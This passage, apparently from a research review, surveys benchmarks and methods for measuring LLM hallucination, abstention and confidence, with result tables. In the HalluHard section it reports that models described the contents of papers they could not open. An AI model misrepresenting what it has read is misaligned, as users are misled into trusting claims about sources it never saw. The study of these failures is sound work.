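The scoring rule also affects which model appears to abstain well. Şenol and colleagues wrote software that sorts each response in EHQ-3000 into one of four types: abstention, hedge, unqualified right answer or unqualified wrong answer. They then combined three scores into an Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ), where *N* is the number of scored responses:

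- EHQ₁ = (abstentions + hedges) / *N*
- EHQ₂ = 1 − (unqualified wrong answers / *N*)
- EHQ₃ = 1 − expected calibration error, using only the unqualified answers
- EHQ = 0.30 · EHQ₁ + 0.45 · EHQ₂ + 0.25 · EHQ₃

EHQ₁ measures restraint, EHQ₂ measures avoidance of unqualified falsehoods, and EHQ₃ measures calibration of stated confidence. The weights reflect the researchers' judgement that unqualified falsehoods do the most harm.

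They ran the test in August 2026, without web access and with reasoning turned off. Of 21 models on their list, 14 entered the main analysis. One of the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed the test, but its provider cut off a third of its answers in mid-sentence, so it could have ranked anywhere from sixth to last of the 15 models that finished. The 14 composite scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, and Anthropic's four Claude models took the first four places. Five of the models show how the parts combine:

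| Model | EHQ₁ | EHQ₂ | EHQ₃ | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 5 Sonnet** | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the most restraint of the 14 models, but Claude 5 Sonnet ranked higher overall because it was much better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint and the second-best calibration. It rarely declined to answer, but its stated confidence was a relatively good guide to which answers to check.

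The researchers caution that EHQ₁ and EHQ₂ overlap. The difference between them is exactly the share of responses that are unqualified right answers. No such answer is possible for invented entities or withheld values, so the two scores are identical on half the test, and across the 14 models they have a correlation of 0.99. Substituting one into the other gives:

EHQ = 0.75 · EHQ₁ + 0.45 · (unqualified right answers / *N*) + 0.25 · EHQ₃

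Restraint therefore dominates the composite. The overlap between two of the scores barely affects the ranking, since dropping either one would move no model by more than two places. But it means the three scores provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

The test also provides little evidence about over-abstention. A model that declined every question would get full marks on EHQ₁ and EHQ₂, although EHQ₃ and the composite would be undefined. Even a correct answer to an obscure question lowers EHQ₁. Only the withheld values have matching questions that the models could answer. In the other categories, the Claude models' lead could reflect a better sense of what they do not know, a general readiness to decline, or both.

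Errors in the sorting software also add uncertainty. Two people independently classified 560 responses and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The software's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41. In this sample, the software understated EHQ₁ by an average of 0.14, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. When the human labels were used instead, the Claude models still took the first four places, but some models moved by up to three places. The broad ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

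### Net score and hallucination rate

EHQ-3000 fixes in advance which questions a model should decline. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, relies on the model's answers instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each has a short, exact answer. The model has no tools, and its instructions explain that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of these are *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, then:

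- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and its threshold for answering is 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
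|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 60 | 45 |
| **Wrong answers** | 38 | 5 |
| **Abstentions** | 2 | 50 |
| **Accuracy** | 60% | 45% |
| **Net score** | 60 − 38 = 22 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 38/40 = 95% | 5/55 = 9% |
| **Share of attempted answers that are wrong** | 38/98 = 39% | 5/50 = 10% |

A has the higher accuracy, but B has the higher net score. Which is better for a given user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost *k* points instead of one, A would score 60 − 38*k* and B would score 45 − 5*k*, so A would score higher for any *k* below about 0.45.

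A's hallucination rate of 95% means that when A fails to get a question right, it nearly always gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false, which for A is only 39%. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, though even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate can show over-abstention. Model B may have known some of the 50 answers it declined to give, but the test does not include a second attempt at those questions.

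The grading also lets a model offer guesses without penalty if it first says that it does not know. In one of the grader's worked examples, a response that disclaims knowledge and then suggests two possible names, one of them right, counts as not attempted. The choice of grader also affects studies that tell models how certain they must be before answering. GPT-5 helped to write and filter the questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour related models.

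### Scores over 2026

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Current results come from version 1.1, which appeared in October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores.

The benchmark's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the second lowest, 11%. The table compares these models with leading ones from the benchmark's launch. Figures marked "~" are calculated from the published ones.

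| Model | Version | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.1 Opus** | 1 | 36% | ~31 | 48% | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4** | 1 | 39% | ~39 | 64% | just above 0 |
| **GPT-5 (high)** | 1 | 39% | ~49 | 81% | ~−10 |
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | 1 | 16% | ~22 | 26% | ~−6 |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 1.1 | ~59% | ~5 | 11% | 54 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 1.1 | 68% | ~22 | ~69% | 46 |
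| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 1.1 | ~49% at most | ~2–4 | 4% | 46 at most |

Within about a year, the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, and the lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% to 4%. The gain in accuracy is probably larger than it looks, because the later questions are harder. But the two best results come from different models. Fable 5.1, the most accurate, still gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it does not get right. Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate, can be at most about 49% accurate, because higher accuracy would have put it among the top three by net score.

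In 2025, the lowest hallucination rates came only with much lower accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate, answered 16% of questions correctly. Carbon has weakened this trade-off, since it has higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than any model at the launch. A model can therefore have both high accuracy and good abstention, but it can also have either without the other. At the launch, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

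A model can also make fewer errors without becoming much better at abstaining. Fable 5.1 gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 49 for GPT-5. If Fable 5.1 had the same hallucination rate as GPT-5, 81%, it would still give only about 26. Most of the difference comes from knowing more answers, and only a little from declining more of the remaining questions.

If developers trained on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public, this does not seem to have distorted the scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

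### Conversations and web search

The tests so far ask one short question at a time. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to measure hallucination in longer exchanges. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Instructions at every turn require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

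A judging system then extracts individual claims from the responses, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. For programming, it counts whole responses that use non-existent packages or functions. Fan and colleagues ran two of the strongest models of late 2025 with and without web search, and found these hallucination rates:

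| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal cases** | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| **Research questions** | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| **Medical guidelines** | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| **Programming** | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| **Average** | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

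Web search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. It helped most with research and medicine, but the rate rose slightly for Claude in programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases.

Search was better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false claims about real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, these shares fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. When a model could see a paper's title but not its contents, it should have said that it could not read the paper, but it often described the contents anyway.

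Models can often answer short factual questions correctly by searching the web. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, close to the highest score possible given errors in the test. The benefit of search depends on whether the answer is a single fact that appears in many places or a detail the model must find in a long document.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation. In the three domains that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, probably because the model builds on its own earlier mistakes. In programming, they fell as the requests became narrower. A test that asks only single questions would miss these effects.

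HalluHard's hallucination rates are not comparable with those of AA-Omniscience. HalluHard measures the share of a model's claims that are hallucinated, so it leaves out abstentions, and it counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination. The constant demand for citations may also lead models to supply details they lack. When Fan and colleagues asked short questions instead, models abstained much more. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning, while DeepSeek's models abstained less, so the decline in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models is not universal.

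The judging system agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Errors of this size could change the result of a close comparison between models, but they could not explain a fall from 60% to 30%.

### Chatbots in public use

In most of these tests, researchers use models through a developer's programming interface, with settings they control. People more often use chatbots, whose developers may change the model, its instructions or its search tools at any time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots directly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

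The staff scored the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, and timeliness includes whether it recognises that its information may be out of date. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country.

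These failures differ from not knowing a birthday, because a chatbot with an outdated figure has an answer that was once right and may not detect that anything is missing. To abstain or add a caveat, it would need to detect that the fact could have changed. Similarly, an answer based on the rules in England may be right for some users but wrong for one in Scotland.

Full Fact's test has only 22 questions, so it covers far less than the large benchmarks and cannot give a general error rate. Its strength is that it repeats the questions. A chatbot that answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday does not have reliable access to the answer, but a benchmark run only on Monday would count the answer as known.

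## Measurable signs that a model knows an answer

A system in use has to decide whether to abstain without a correct answer to check against. Researchers have therefore looked for signals in the model's output probabilities, its repeated answers and its internal activations. They usually measure how well a signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones by its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

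The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The software computes it while generating the text, so it costs nothing extra, though not every commercial service reveals it. The plain product of token probabilities penalises long answers, because each further token multiplies it by a number below 1. Researchers therefore often average over the *N* tokens. One such average is perplexity, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use before adjusting it with measurements of how activations change between layers:

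perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a total probability of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.41. Perplexity reaches its minimum of 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

This signal mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so each gets a lower probability even though all three give the same answer. Asking for a one-word answer reduces the problem. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) did this with LLaMA-3-8B in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, and the AUROC of its token probabilities rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on Mintaka, a set of factual questions.

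Token probabilities can also give a signal before the answer begins. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the highest score among tokens that could start an abstention, such as the beginning of "Don't know", from the highest score among tokens that could start an answer. Across 30 pairings of a model with a question set, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91, averaging 0.81. But the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or came without the document needed to answer them, so the result is little evidence of how well the margin works for facts that one model has stored and another has not.

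### P(True) and P(IK)

A model can also judge an answer after producing it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed Anthropic's models a question with one of their own answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". The researcher reads it from the output probabilities, whereas the model states verbal confidence in its text. Measuring P(True) requires one more short run of the model, and it improved when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question.

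P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled many answers to each training question and recorded the share that were right. They then trained an extra output on the model to predict that share from the question alone. Training requires a large set of questions with known answers, but each estimate afterwards needs only one pass over the question.

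When trained on trivia, P(IK) helped to identify which mathematics, programming and story-completion questions a model could answer, although its values were poorly calibrated on them. A measure of whether a model has access to an answer should rise when the model is given a relevant document, and P(IK) did, even though the researchers had trained it only on questions without documents.

In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues raised an objection that has since become central. A model trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether it can answer the question itself. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. Training each model on the other's results instead of its own made only a small difference.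 P(IK) therefore contained some information about the particular model, but much of it may have been general difficulty.

Researchers now often obtain both signals by prompting alone. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks open models a two-option question and averages each option letter's probability over both orders of the options. Moon cautions that neither signal is a probability of being correct until someone recalibrates it on questions with known answers. Recalibration may not carry over to other questions. Moon calibrated a cut-off on P(True) using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, that cut-off did worse than offering the model the reply "I abstain".

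### Agreement across repeated samples

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy measures this variation while ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question.
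2. They group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. They estimate the probability *P*(*C*) of each group *C* and compute the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ *P*(*C*) · ln *P*(*C*).

The probability of a group can come from the token probabilities of its answers. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers that fall into the group, and so works with any chatbot that returns text. Suppose the answers form groups of 5, 3 and 2:

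SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if they all have the same meaning to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all have different meanings. The calculation does not depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may say so ten times and get an entropy of 0, the same as a model that says Canberra ten times.

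The method requires ten answers instead of one, and Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. These comparisons take 18 judgements if all ten answers agree and 90 if all ten differ. The grouping can also be wrong. When they asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The method put these in separate groups and so overstated the uncertainty.

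Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the model's final activations, a simplified form of P(IK), reached 0.687 and did worse when trained on questions from other datasets. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking could differ with newer models.

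Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors a model learned from its training data. Later methods refine the measurement but often keep the same premise. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer.

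### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well each signal separated right answers from consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. They took each model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error consistent if all 16 meant the same. The AUROCs below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, on trivia and science. The last two rows are for probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

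| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Token probability** | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| **P(True)** | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| **Probe trained on the same question set** | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| **Probe trained on the other question set** | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to do badly on consistent errors, because they are defined by agreement between samples. The drop in the other signals' performance is more informative. Token probability and P(True) need only one answer, but they were also much worse at detecting errors that the model would repeat. Performance fell least for probes trained on the same question set, though it was still well below its usual level. Probes trained on the other set had a slightly larger average drop than P(True).

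Consistent errors may also become a larger share of all errors as models get larger. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly, so they probably counted more errors as consistent than they would have at a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used. But the lower temperature does not obviously explain why only the varying errors became rarer in larger models.

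A second model can help detect consistent errors, because models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the first probe's. For probes trained on the other question set, this raised the AUROC on consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations. In that case the improvement comes from the checker's knowledge and does not show whether the first model could have recognised its own error.

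### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. In LLaMA-3-8B the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Researchers train the probe on the model's hidden states for many questions and a record of which answers were right. Using the probe takes almost no computation, but it works only for the model it was trained on. It also requires access to that model's hidden states, so outsiders can probe open models but generally not commercial ones.

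In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the tokens that state the answer and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a similar gap, measured with two probes. One probe, trained to predict the right option, was right more often than the model's own answers. The other, trained to predict the option the model would choose, often did so with over 90% accuracy.

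Some probes score almost perfectly on a single benchmark. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on three models had AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA and from 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the same study, no method based on repeated samples exceeded 0.55 on any benchmark. The probes' scores show that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers in these benchmarks, but they do not show what the difference is, because a probe will use any regularity that separates the two groups in its training data.

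### Knowledge, familiarity or question type

Critics argue that probes often detect whether a question is of an easy type or about a familiar subject, rather than whether the model knows the answer. This matters for abstention because a user may ask a hard question about a famous person. A system that answers whenever the subject is familiar would then give a false answer, and its abstentions would not depend on whether it knows the answer.

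Seo and colleagues tested how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They gave each question to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too few to store many facts, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier took no information about LLaMA as input, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on five sets of short factual questions. It could use cues such as the topic, because LLaMA was better at some topics than others, or the format, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is often right.

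They then rearranged the questions in ParaRel, one of the five sets, so that training and test questions shared no topics:

| Predictor of LLaMA-3-8B's success on ParaRel | Shared topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder that reads only the question** | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| **Probe on LLaMA's hidden states** | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| **Token probability of a one-word answer** | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe's score fell sharply on new topics because much of its apparent skill had come from recognising topics. It still beat the question-only encoder by 13 points, compared with 6 points when topics were shared. Its lead over the encoder is only a rough measure of what it learned about LLaMA itself, because AUROCs are not additive and the encoder may miss some cues in the question. On new topics, a single output probability also did slightly better than the probe, which used thousands of activations. These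 results show that a detector needs testing on new topics.

Other studies have found a smaller drop in performance when a detector is tested on a new set of questions. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a detector trained on two sets of questions had an average AUROC of 0.748 on a third, compared with 0.793 when its training and test questions came from the same set.

#### Familiar subjects

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity by training probes to separate popular names from invented ones. The probes used only the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The dataset contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones.

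The probes separated real from invented names in all four model families tested. In the two families that had received extra training on Polish text, the score also rose with popularity, and each model's average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other two, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. The extra training seems to have caused much of the difference, since the correlation was 0.28 for the Polish model PLLuM-12B and 0.10 for its base model.

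A model can recognise a name without being able to answer questions about it. Qwen3-14B distinguished real names from invented ones, but at most 16% of its answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of names. For Bielik-11B, one of the Polish models, accuracy rose from 6% for the least popular tenth to 68% for the most popular. A probe that detects only whether a name is real would therefore be a poor guide to when Qwen3 should abstain.

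Familiarity scores still helped to predict errors in both Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and type of subject, so the probe measured something about the model beyond the subject's public popularity. Detectors that could also examine the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

Changing the language of the question hardly affected the probes as long as the names stayed the same. Brzezinka also trained probes on questions in one language and tested them on questions in the other language about new names. These probes retained 98–100% of their performance in the Bielik models but only 74–93% in the Gemma models. This is consistent with a signal that depends mainly on the name.

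#### False answers about familiar subjects

False answers are hardest for a probe to detect when the model has learned a lot about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned to associate him closely with that city. They contrast this with a guess that an obscure person was born in Portland, which is not based on any association with the person.

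To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers prevented the model from passing information from the subject's name to the point where it produces the answer. They then measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers trained and tested detectors separately for each kind of error, always against right answers:

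| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden state at the last token** | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| **Hidden state at the subject's name** | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| **Attention to the subject's name** | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| **Token probability** | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| **Wikipedia page views of the subject** | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the model, yet they identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. A high score on such errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects whether the model knows the answer. On associated errors, page views and token probability were no better than chance. The probe at the last token did better than chance, so hidden states may carry some information about truth, but too little for a reliable decision.

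Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors in a way that guarantees some similarity between associated errors and right answers, since both depend strongly on the subject's name. But the similarity also appeared when they disturbed parts of the computation they had not used for sorting. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave much the same results, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63 for the probe at the last token.

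Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall but a larger share of its errors on well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by page views. In the most popular group, LLaMA was right 52% of the time, and 14% of its answers were associated errors, which is about 29% of its errors in that group. Popularity does not explain every hard-to-detect error, though. *The Detectability Gap* tested whether popularity could account for such errors on PopQA and found an AUROC of only 0.41.

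A model may make a confident error about a fact that it can state correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) first identified facts that three open models gave consistently when asked directly. When the prompt was changed without changing the meaning of the question, some of the answers became wrong. These confident errors occurred at rates from 9% to 43%, and methods that reduced errors well on average often failed on them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already reported that models can be highly certain of a false answer despite knowing the right one. Familiarity with the subject cannot distinguish these errors from correct answers, because the subject is the same in both prompts. A probe trained specifically on these errors did 1–5% better than general methods.

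#### Evidence for more than familiarity

Comparing two answers to the same question rules out topic and familiarity as explanations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this comparison on models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Hidden states still gave some indication of which answer would be right. A related test used 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens. A probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for visible features of the text. Only 45 of the responses were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise. Across different questions, hidden states did not beat every method that read only the visible text.

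Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked how much a probe adds to the model's own output probabilities. They gave models premises and a conclusion that either followed from them or contained one change that made it invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

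Most of this information was already in the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, but the model scored "yes" higher every time. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using any activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 for the probe.

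The researchers also removed the premises to test whether the probe was merely detecting implausible conclusions. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so plausibility explained much of the result but not all of it. For invalid conclusions that used the same words in different roles, AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, so in these cases the probe must have depended largely on whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

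When the models instead wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, under strict grading, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without examining the models' activations.

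These experiments concern logic, where the model can work out the answer from the prompt. Recalling facts may be different. Villuri and colleagues note that *Inside-Out* found scores from hidden states to be 40% better, in relative terms, than output probabilities at identifying right answers to factual questions. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe for factual knowledge with output probabilities on the same questions, and to test it on new topics and on false answers about familiar subjects.

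## How stated confidence compares with what a model knows

Stated confidence is available from any chatbot, unlike output probabilities and hidden states, but it can differ from the model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. It may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than whether this model knows the answer.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask a model for an answer and a numerical confidence together. For example, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, told 15 models to choose an option from A to D and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was right. Other researchers ask for a phrase instead of a number. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced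 values between 0 and 1. A model can also divide its probability among several possible answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that this gave better calibration than a single number.

Researchers can ask a model about its confidence before or after it answers. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked models beforehand whether they could answer, yes or no. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked in a separate step afterwards, and found that a model's reported confidence predicted whether it would later withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

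When a model rates its confidence in an answer already given, the rating depends partly on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models the same answers, either as the model's own message or as part of the user's. Confidence was higher when the answers appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence, but this alone does not necessarily improve how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

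Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that scores from slightly different prompts barely correlated. Larger models seem more stable. In *Look It Up* (2025), scores from two phrasings of the request had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, although the test used only 100 questions and both phrasings asked for a number between 0 and 1.

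A model's stated confidence depends partly on the scale it is given. On a scale from 0 to 100, models mostly choose a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 consistently made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's accuracy. A threshold of 80% can therefore select different answers depending on which scale the developer used.

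### How overconfident models are

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) · Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. A model that picked at random among four options and always reported 25% would score 0.25 · 0.75² + 0.75 · 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

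The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so reporting 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of about 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which means its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly. Reporting that figure every time would have given a score of about 0.208, so the volunteer gained more from varying their confidence.

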